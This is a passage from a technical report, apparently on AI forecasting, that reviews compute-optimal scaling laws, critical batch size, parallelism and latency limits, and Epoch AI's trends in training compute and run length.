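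Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers, and they make up a large share of a tiny model but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's results to simulate models as small as Kaplan's, left out the embeddings, and got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

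The two explanations give different weight to the last layer, since counting it closed less than half of the gap in Porian's experiments. But both attribute Kaplan's high exponent to problems that are worst in small models, and both support Hoffmann's value of about one half.

One of Hoffmann's own results still did not fit. Around Chinchilla's scale, the published formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods recommended about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded its results too coarsely. The paper had also given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, a precision that would have required some 600,000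 training runs. The new fit is

loss = 1.82 + 482 / parameters^0.348 + 2085 / tokens^0.366

The corrected analysis gives an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, which removes the conflict and strengthens the main finding. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later altered the original analysis in several ways and also confirmed its guidance.

The corrected formula implies that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its limited size added 0.05 to its loss, while its limited training data added 0.13. For Chinchilla, each added about 0.08, and the predicted loss is 1.97, compared with 2.00 for Gopher.

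The same formula also predicts that missing the best model size by a factor of two has little effect on loss. With Chinchilla's compute, a model half or twice its size would have a predicted loss only about 0.005 higher.

### Training beyond the optimum

Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. A company that expects many customers may prefer a smaller model, as in the $100 million example, because it also pays for inference. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss that a developer wants and looked for the size that minimises

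6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × inference tokens

By the corrected formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters could match its loss with 2.6 times as many training tokens, which would take about 30% more training compute. Each token of inference would then take 70 billion fewer FLOP, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need 21 times as many training tokens and five times the training compute, and a model with less than about 15% of the parameters could not match the loss with any amount of data.

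Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens with it. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would cut total compute by 28%. They used Hoffmann's original coefficients, so the exact saving is doubtful, but the finding that the smaller model saves compute does not depend on them. The calculation also assumes that the developer can predict demand before training.

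A formula fitted to runs with fewer than 100 tokens per parameter might fail for much longer ones. To check, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000. More text was still reducing loss at the end of training. But loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted only to the shorter runs predicted, so forecasts based on such runs overstate the benefit of long training.

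Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested whether small experiments can predict the results of overtraining, which is training on more tokens than the optimum. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. From small runs, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as all the runs used to make the prediction. They also found that the reducible loss (the part above E) falls at about the same rate with compute at every ratio of tokens to parameters.

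If all developers overtrained by the same factor, model size would still grow as the square root of compute, and a forecaster would only need a different constant. But the factor varies between developers, because it depends on how much use they expect the model to get and how they plan to run it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the calculation to developers who generate several answers to each question, which further favors small models because they need less compute to run.

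### Mixture-of-experts models

Hoffmann and colleagues studied dense models. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, repeated the fixed-compute experiment with mixture-of-experts models, varying the share of experts that stay inactive on each token. At every compute budget they tried, raising that share increased the best total number of parameters, reduced the best number of active parameters, and lowered the loss. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five budgets.

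*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) uses results from more than 300 trained models to predict how much compute a given design saves. Its researchers tested the prediction by building a model with 17.5 billion total parameters, which used compute more than seven times as efficiently as an equivalent dense model.

With these designs, the best model size for a given amount of compute depends on the share of experts that are inactive, and developers choose that share partly for practical reasons. For example, Abnar and colleagues found that when memory limits the total number of parameters, it is better to keep more of them active. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reports that the loss barely changes when the ratio of total to active parameters moves slightly away from its best value. Two developers with equal compute and equally good models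 may therefore report quite different parameter counts.

### Repeated data

Hoffmann's experiments also assumed a plentiful supply of new text. When text runs short, developers train for several epochs, or passes through the same data. A repeated token takes as much compute as a new one but is less useful for training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an earlier law in which the first few repetitions are worth almost as much as new text, after which their value decays exponentially. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) adds that the number of useful repetitions grows with dataset size.

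Repeating training data too many times can break the usual power law between compute and loss. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), researchers trained networks to predict the forces between atoms on 1% of their data, repeated 100 times. The networks overfitted, learning peculiarities of the examples that do not hold elsewhere, and the power law failed. Adding altered copies of the data restored the power law.

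Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that Hoffmann's formula cannot represent overfitting and does not distinguish the number of examples seen from the number of different examples available. He tested a replacement that does both on networks for vision, scientific problems and language, and refitted it to five published sets of language-model results. Under his formula, the best split is the same as Hoffmann's when data are free, but as data become more expensive, it is better to use smaller datasets and train for more epochs.

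A developer who has run out of new text cannot follow the 20-token rule, because the rule requires more text as compute grows. The developer has to use the extra compute on a larger model, more epochs, or text derived from existing data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a law for this last case that covers both paraphrased and repeated text. How much model size grows with compute then depends on the supply of data, which a forecaster cannot infer from the compute budget.

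### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning weakens the link further, because developers usually apply it to a model that they have already trained on text (a stage called pretraining) and whose size they no longer change. The largest published experiment is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 chip-hours. They measured the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at mathematics problems that a model gets right, and found that it follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases:

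pass rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted the run's course up to 100,000 chip-hours.

An outsider could easily overestimate the model's size from that run's chip-hours. Someone who assumed that the 100,000 chip-hours were ordinary training on H100 chips at 40% utilisation would infer from the 20-token rule that the model had about 35 billion parameters, more than four times the real number. The actual chips were newer and faster, so accounting for their speed would make the overestimate larger.

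Model size still affects the result. Khatri and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Details of the method matter too, since doing one calculation at higher precision raised the smaller model's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version. Khatri and colleagues left scaling laws covering model size and pretraining compute to future work.

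In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess, where good models can be small. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, trying 36 combinations of the two stages. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. These shares were best for solving a puzzle at the first attempt. When the model had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped less, and further pretraining was often the better use of compute.

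If language models behave in the same way, then as budgets grow, a rising share of compute will go to reinforcement learning, which does not enlarge the model. That share was once small. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but they also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3.

Reinforcement learning does not yet have a rule as simple as 20 tokens per parameter. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters at equal compute. Larger models generally did better, but the 32-billion-parameter model led the 72-billion-parameter model at first because it could take more training steps with the same compute. Forecasts are also reliable only over a short range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports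 that predictions in mathematics were good up to about twice the compute, while those in coding and planning were more erratic.

### From loss to useful work

Forecasters of transformative AI want to know what a model can do in the economy, which none of these experiments measured. Gadre and colleagues came closest. They used the loss to predict a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 benchmark tasks to within one percentage point. They could not reliably predict results on individual tasks, and they had selected tasks on which a small model already did clearly better than chance, which excluded any task that only much larger models can do.

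Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. Abnar and colleagues found that among models with the same loss, those with fewer active parameters did worse at reading comprehension. They suspected that such models do too little computation per token for tasks that require reasoning.

The experiments were also limited in scale. The largest model in the fits by Hoffmann et al. had 16 billion parameters, and their only test beyond that size was the comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher. They noticed that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law implies, so their rule may recommend models that are too large at budgets beyond those they tested. The experiments can help a forecaster convert compute into model size, but they don't show how much of either a transformative model needs.

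### When compute determines size

The objection that compute determines size is correct when the developer wants the lowest loss for its training compute, knows the right rule, uses a dense model, has enough new text, and does little reinforcement learning. Chinchilla met all of these conditions. For other models, one can test the objection by calculating a size from the training compute at 20 tokens per parameter and comparing it with the real size. The table shows this comparison for three models from 2020 to 2022, using figures Hoffmann and colleagues collected, and for three later models.

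| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters implied by compute | Actual parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 51 billion | 175 billion |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 65 billion | 280 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10^23 | 85 billion | 530 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10^25 | 551 billion | 405 billion |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 229 billion | 70 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4 (larger model) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 284 billion | 49 billion active, 1.6 trillion in total |

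The estimates are too low for the early models, whose developers followed the trend towards larger models that Kaplan's rule encouraged, and too high for Llama and Apertus, which were trained on far more text than the rule recommends. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4 is nearly six times its active parameter count but less than a fifth of its total.

No estimate in the table is wrong by more than a factor of about six, which is accurate enough to tell a model like GPT-3 from one a hundred times smaller. The objection is therefore somewhat persuasive for large language models when a forecaster needs only a rough idea of size. It is less persuasive for other kinds of model, because the best split depends on the data. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), the best size for models trained on written descriptions of molecules grows faster with compute than the best amount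 of data does. A forecaster would need a separate set of experiments for the networks in cars.

The objection also takes the training compute as known, whereas the 2020 exchange about cars began from total spending. And it leaves out how long a run takes, which depends partly on how many tokens the developer can process per step before larger batches stop helping.

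## Experiments on how far training can be done in parallel

Training steps have to happen in order, because each one starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Within a step, the model's layers also have to be computed one after another. Extra chips can only divide the work within a step, so a developer who wants to finish sooner must take fewer steps with larger batches or make each step faster. Both methods have limits, and a developer near those limits pays more and more for each day saved.

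### The critical batch size

Each training step moves the parameters in a direction called the gradient, which the program estimates from the examples in the batch, much as a pollster estimates public opinion from a sample. Asking 20 people instead of 10 improves a poll a good deal, but asking two million instead of one million hardly changes the result.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this idea into a formula. They measured how much the gradient varies from one example to the next, relative to the size of the true gradient, and called the result the noise scale. The progress a step makes is then

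progress = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. When the batch is much larger, doubling it achieves almost nothing. Over a whole run, this gives a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E that a model needs to reach a given performance:

(S / Smin − 1) × (E / Emin − 1) = 1

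Smin is the minimum number of steps, which a run approaches with very large batches, and Emin is the minimum number of examples, which it approaches with small batches. The critical batch size is Emin divided by Smin. At that batch size both brackets equal 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

Suppose a language model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens. Its critical batch size is 1 million tokens, and the curve gives these options:

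| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

All three runs produce a model of the same size and quality. Raising the batch size from 100,000 to 1 million tokens multiplies the compute by 1.8 and cuts the number of steps by 82%. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million multiplies the compute by 5.5 and cuts the steps by only 45%.

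McCandlish and colleagues tested the curve on image, language and game-playing tasks, training at many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate for each. The curve fitted most tasks well. The critical batch size was only 20 images for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers. It was at least 10 million observations for the team version of the video game Dota 2, but that figure is based on the noise scale and the batch size OpenAI was already using, because measuring the full curve would have taken too much compute. The number of chips or parallel games a developer can use efficiently therefore depends heavily on the task.

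### Whether it grows with the model or with the data

If larger models could use larger batches, developers could train them on more chips without taking more time. McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's size had little effect on the noise scale at a given loss. But larger models reach a lower loss, and the noise scale rises as loss falls. Developers also usually train larger models on more data, so it was unclear whether model size or the amount of data raised the critical batch size.

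Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the effects of model size and data size on the critical batch size. They trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. When they increased parameters and data together, the critical batch size grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.47. When they held the data at about 3 billion tokens and increased only the parameters, the exponent fell to 0.087, so a model ten times as large could use a batch only 22% larger. When they held the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data, the critical batch size grew about as much as when both increased.

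Their definition of the critical batch size is stricter than the original. They define it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict, which on the 2018 curve is about a fifth of the original critical batch size. The two papers' trends can therefore be compared, but not their absolute numbers.

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion using the original definition of critical batch size, a different collection of text and a different training set-up. In its experiments, the critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and did not depend on model size. This close agreement despite the different methods is good evidence for the trend, at least for small models.

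Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested larger models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from various points in a training run, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch size that did not noticeably raise the loss. This batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for both models. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch size that grew during the run. It reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

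These measurements support the view that model size matters little. But the noise scale underestimated the measured critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, so it is a poor guide for language models. Bergsma and colleagues did find that the trade-off curve itself fits reasonably well. Also, if the critical batch size levels off during a run, it may not keep growing as the square root of the data in much longer runs. Merrill and colleagues could not say whether the two findings are compatible.

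Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, added batch size and steps to the loss formula from the Chinchilla experiments:

loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / batch size^β + C / steps^γ

Here E is again the loss of a perfect predictor. Increasing the batch size does not reduce the terms for parameters and steps, so bigger batches cannot make up for a small model or a very short run. Fitted to 246 existing results, the formula gives a best batch size that grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.57. The best batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, and it is smaller than the critical batch size. The formula assumes that model size does not affect the best batch size, so the fit is not independent evidence for that. The fit also put E at about zero, which cannot be right for human language, and Schaipp takes this as a sign that the formula does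 not describe the effect of model size perfectly.

The limit also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that a newer optimiser, Muon, kept working well at batch sizes where the usual one, AdamW, became inefficient or unstable. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), raising the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the loss by at most 0.004 in training runs of 10.4 billion tokens.

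Real training runs may be able to use more parallelism than they do. Olmo 3's developers trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens with a batch size of 8 million tokens, but the law that Zhang and colleagues fitted gives a critical batch size of about 22 million for that much data. The developers could probably have doubled the batch size and the number of chips and finished in little more than half the time, using slightly more compute. This estimate extrapolates the law to over 200 times as much data as a typical run in the experiments, but the critical batch size of 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured supports the same conclusion.

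### What speed costs

Bergsma and colleagues rewrote the trade-off curve as a formula for compute:

compute = minimum compute × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

Suppose that the earlier $14 million run, which trained a model with 290 billion parameters in 100 days, used a batch a fifth of the critical size, and that the developer can add chips in proportion to the batch without losing utilisation.

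| Batch size / critical batch size | Chips | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,900 | 100 | $14 million |
| 1 | 14,500 | 33 | $23 million |
| 5 | 72,500 | 20 | $70 million |

The developer who pays $70 million gets the same model as the one who pays $14 million, but 80 days earlier. A forecaster who saw the $70 million cost and applied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would infer a model with 650 billion parameters. Knowing the training compute would not correct the mistake, because the faster run performs five times as many operations as the slower one.

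Language-model developers probably waste much less compute than this. Bergsma and colleagues checked DeepSeek's published rule for choosing batch sizes and found that, for modern model sizes, it generally gives batches below the critical size. By their formula, runs with batches this small use less than twice the minimum compute, which would make an estimate of model size too high by a factor of at most 1.4.

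A developer who wants to finish training quickly may also choose a smaller model and train it on more data. More data raises the critical batch size, and a smaller model takes less time per step. When Bergsma and colleagues trained with large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter beat models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter on both compute and time. The advantage depends on how well the work on a single example can be split across chips. If it could be split perfectly, a step would take the same time for a model of any size, and the fastest way to reach a given loss would be to train a large model on little data, which would use a lot of compute.

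### Splitting one run over many chips

Developers have four main ways to divide the work of a training step. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) worked out how much communication each requires.

| What the developer splits | What each chip or group of chips does | What they must exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The batch (data parallelism) | Processes different examples with its own copy of the model | Gradients for all parameters, once per step |
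| The layers (pipeline parallelism) | Handles a few consecutive layers | The results for each token, wherever one group's layers end |
| The matrices (tensor parallelism) | Handles part of every layer's calculation | Partial results, after every one or two matrix multiplications |
| The experts (expert parallelism) | Holds some experts of a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens on their way to and from their experts, in each layer |

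When a developer splits a batch across copies of a model, each copy receives about two numbers per parameter at every step, whatever the batch size. A larger batch therefore needs less communication per example. But the critical batch size limits how large the batch can usefully be, and so how far the developer can split it.

Splitting the layers needs little communication but can leave chips idle. If eight groups of chips each hold an eighth of the layers and the whole batch passes through at once, only one group works at a time. Developers therefore cut the batch into pieces and send them through one after another, so that several groups can work at once. With P groups and m pieces, each group is idle for a fraction (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m) of the time, which is 18% for eight groups and 32 pieces. Better schedules can remove nearly all the idle time, but they also need many pieces.

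Splitting the matrices requires the most frequent communication, so developers usually do it only between chips with very fast connections, such as the eight in one server. They combine it with the other methods because the total number of chips is the product of the number of ways each method splits the work, while the communication each method requires grows at most in proportion to its own number. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, a language model whose developers split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, for a total of 4,096 chips.

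Cutting the work into smaller pieces eventually slows down each chip as well. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² transfers to and from memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight and the transfers by a factor of four, so below some size the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, that size is around 900 rows.

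### Limits from data movement and latency

Testing these limits directly would take millions of chips, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated them. For a given amount of training compute, their program searched for the smallest cluster that could finish in three months and the best way to split the work. For dense models on H100 chips, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once training compute reached about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 400 times the compute of the largest known run as of 2024, which used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

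Beyond that point a developer can still train faster by adding chips, but gets less training compute per dollar. In a typical case, utilisation is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips do only four times as much useful work. An oversized batch, by contrast, wastes the compute itself.

The minimum time that each operation takes also sets a hard limit, called the "latency wall". Epoch AI assumes 9 microseconds for a matrix multiplication and the communication that follows it. A model with 120 layers needs at least four of these per layer in every step, so each step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. Three months of training therefore allows about 1.8 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has nearly 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train. More chips would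 not raise this limit, because the steps and layers still have to run one after another.

Both figures are sensitive to the assumptions. The maximum training compute grows with the square of the run's duration and the square of the batch size, and shrinks with the square of the number of layers. The table shows how other assumptions change the point at which utilisation starts to fall, again for dense models on H100s.

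| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10^28 |
| One tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 |
| The fastest type of connection between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10^30 |
| Batch size grows as DeepSeek's rule implies | 3 × 10^33 |

The baseline assumes that batch size grows as training compute to the power of one sixth, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived from the 2018 theory and the Chinchilla results. Zhang and colleagues published their experiments days before Epoch AI published its account, which therefore includes the revised figure of 3 × 10^30. That figure now has better support than the baseline, since Bergsma and colleagues also found that batch size grows with data at nearly the same rate as Zhang and colleagues reported. But it extrapolates a trend from runs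 of tens of billions of tokens to runs of more than 10^15 tokens, and the levelling-off that Merrill and colleagues saw would bring the limit back down.

Mixture-of-experts models may allow more parallelism. The simulation assumed that their critical batch size grows as the square root of the number of experts, an assumption with little evidence behind it in 2024. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) supports the direction of this assumption. Each expert receives a fraction of the batch, so its gradient is noisier. The best batch size therefore rises as the fraction falls, though less than proportionally. Other simplifications, such as assuming that chips never break down, make the simulated limits too high.

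Developers may run out of money before any of these limits affects them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. But the limits do matter for some of Cotra's estimates. Her Short Horizon hypothesis has a central estimate near 10^31 FLOP, and her main estimate for the size of a transformative network is about 300 trillion parameters, so a training run on that scale would come within a factor of two of the latency wall. On the baseline assumptions, a developer could barely finish the run in three months however much it spent, and would pay far more per useful FLOP than the usual conversion from dollars implies. The Lifetime Anchor's central estimate of 10^27 FLOP is below every figure in the table, so a forecaster using that hypothesis can convert dollars into training compute without allowing for these limits.

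## What records of many training runs show

Experiments can establish how developers should use their compute, but forecasters need records of training runs to learn how developers have used it. They rely heavily on a database kept by Epoch AI, which lists published models with their training compute, chips, training time and size where Epoch can find or estimate them. Epoch used these records to work out how much of the growth in training compute came from faster chips, more chips and longer runs.

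### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

The analysis covers models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each quantity, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the values over time, which gives a constant yearly multiple. It then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results depended on which models were included.

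| Quantity | Median yearly multiple | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| All three, multiplied model by model | 4.27 | 3.58 to 4.93 |
| Training compute | 4.17 | 3.74 to 4.62 |

The first three medians multiply to compute growth of only 3.65 times a year, not 4.17. Over six years, the higher rate yields more than twice as much compute. Apart from changes in utilisation, the three should multiply to the total, but only if they describe the same runs. One developer may publish the number of chips but not the training time, and another the reverse, so each trend is fitted to a different set of models. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to these gaps in the data. When it used only the models with all three values and multiplied them before fitting a line, it got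 4.27, which is not significantly different from 4.17.

Utilisation may also have risen slightly. Among the 22 models with an estimate, it grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would raise the product of the medians to 4.0. Epoch AI left utilisation out because the sample was so small.

Epoch AI compared the three contributions by dividing the logarithm of each multiple by the sum of the logarithms. The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, training time for about a third, and chip speed for the rest. The split depends somewhat on the sample. The number of chips accounts for 48% if the sample is the top five models instead of the top ten.

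A forecaster cannot tell from these shares how fast compute would have grown if chip speed, chip numbers or training time had stood still. All three rose over the same years, as did budgets, and a developer that cannot get enough chips may train for longer to make up for it. The shares also leave out model size, which chips and training time do not determine on their own.

### Runs that never enter the database

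In its records, Epoch AI counts a model as notable if its paper has over 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it has historical importance, or many people use a product built on it. Many notable models have no compute estimate. For sizes well below the frontier, Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections. The records also omit runs that companies never announced. They are therefore poor evidence about expensive failures, which matter a good deal to an argument based on money spent without success.

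Unusual models can also change the estimated growth rate. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that compute at the frontier had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. That estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two of DeepMind's Go programs, and including them lowers it to 3.3. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, so ranking near the top by compute doesn't mean they were large models.

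More recent figures are somewhat higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

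The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than training compute. If both rates continue, developers will have to make up a further factor of two in compute every year. They could train for longer, use their chips more efficiently, or devote a larger share of the world's chips to their biggest runs.

### Why very long runs may not pay

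In a separate analysis of 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it appeared, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, the 90 days that large runs often took in 2024 would become about eight months in 2027, and there may be a limit to how long developers will train.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that such growth cannot continue for long. They considered a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, who can either buy chips now and train for a long time or wait for better chips and train for a shorter time. If chips improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T gets

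compute = budget × H × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H is the compute that a dollar's worth of chips could do per year at time zero. Waiting one more day makes the chips slightly better and the run slightly shorter. The gain is a fraction g per year of waiting, and the loss is a fraction 1 / (T − S). Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the run would last longer than 1/g years, and the best length is exactly 1/g.

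Faster progress shortens the best run length because it increases the benefit of starting later without changing how much training time is lost by waiting. If the rate of progress g doubles, the best length halves. Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips, since a developer who starts later can use them too, and the two rates add together.

Epoch AI's later analysis estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and that the chip performance a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Together these multiply the value of a dollar by 4.05 each year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40. The best length for a training run is then 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Suppose a developer at these rates has a deadline 24 months away.

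| Length of run | Wait before starting | Efficiency at the start | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | none | 1.0 | 24 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4.1 | 49 |
| 8.6 months | 15.4 months | 6.0 | 52 |
| 6 months | 18 months | 8.2 | 49 |
| 3 months | 21 months | 11.6 | 35 |

The last column is the length of the run multiplied by its efficiency. Effective compute means training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A two-year run achieves less than half as much as the best run, but a run of six months or a year falls only about 6% short of it. Nine months is therefore better understood as the middle of a broad range than as a strict limit.

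Epoch AI's own estimate of the best length for a training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Its median estimate is that training time will reach the limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing replaced that growth, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, as far as their budgets and the critical batch size allow.

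### Reasons why runs could last longer

The best length for a training run depends heavily on what the developer has to commit to at the start. Sevilla and colleagues calculated it for several cases, using the growth rates available to them in 2022.

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate g | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
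| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

A growing budget is a reason to delay a training run only if the developer must buy all its chips before starting. A developer that can add chips during the run benefits from later funding anyway, so the best run length in the third case goes back up to 3.6 years. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps adding new chips but cannot change its algorithms, and found a best run length of 10.2 months.

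That result still uses the 2022 rates. With the newer rates for algorithms and chips, and spending that grows 3.5-fold a year, the same formula gives a little over six months. Most of the chips would arrive late in the run, so an early start would add little compute and would commit the developer to old algorithms.

The case for a limit on training length is weaker if developers can also change their methods partway through. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a forum post based on a 2023 research project, reports comments from people associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models. They thought that new methods could lengthen a run, because researchers may adopt them during training instead of starting again. They also said that progress is too hard to predict to plan around.

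The post tested the theory on 95 training runs. The longest, in 2019, lasted six months, which contradicted only the strictest version of the limit. But developers did not seem to choose their run lengths as the theory assumes. On average, their chips were two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the compute they got per dollar, and longer runs did not use worse chips. A company can also use its chips for something else after a run, so buying them late wastes less money than the theory implies.

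The post concluded that the theory is wrong about how developers decide, though the limits it sets remain plausible. In a comment, a researcher at Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold while chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. Competition is probably the better reason to expect such a limit, since a company can see its rivals' releases but can only guess at next year's algorithms.

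### Parameter counts up to 2024

Parameter counts have not grown as steadily as compute. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) divides their history into two periods. Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model grew from 117 million to 175 billion parameters in two years. He estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion. If that trend had continued, the largest models would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024.

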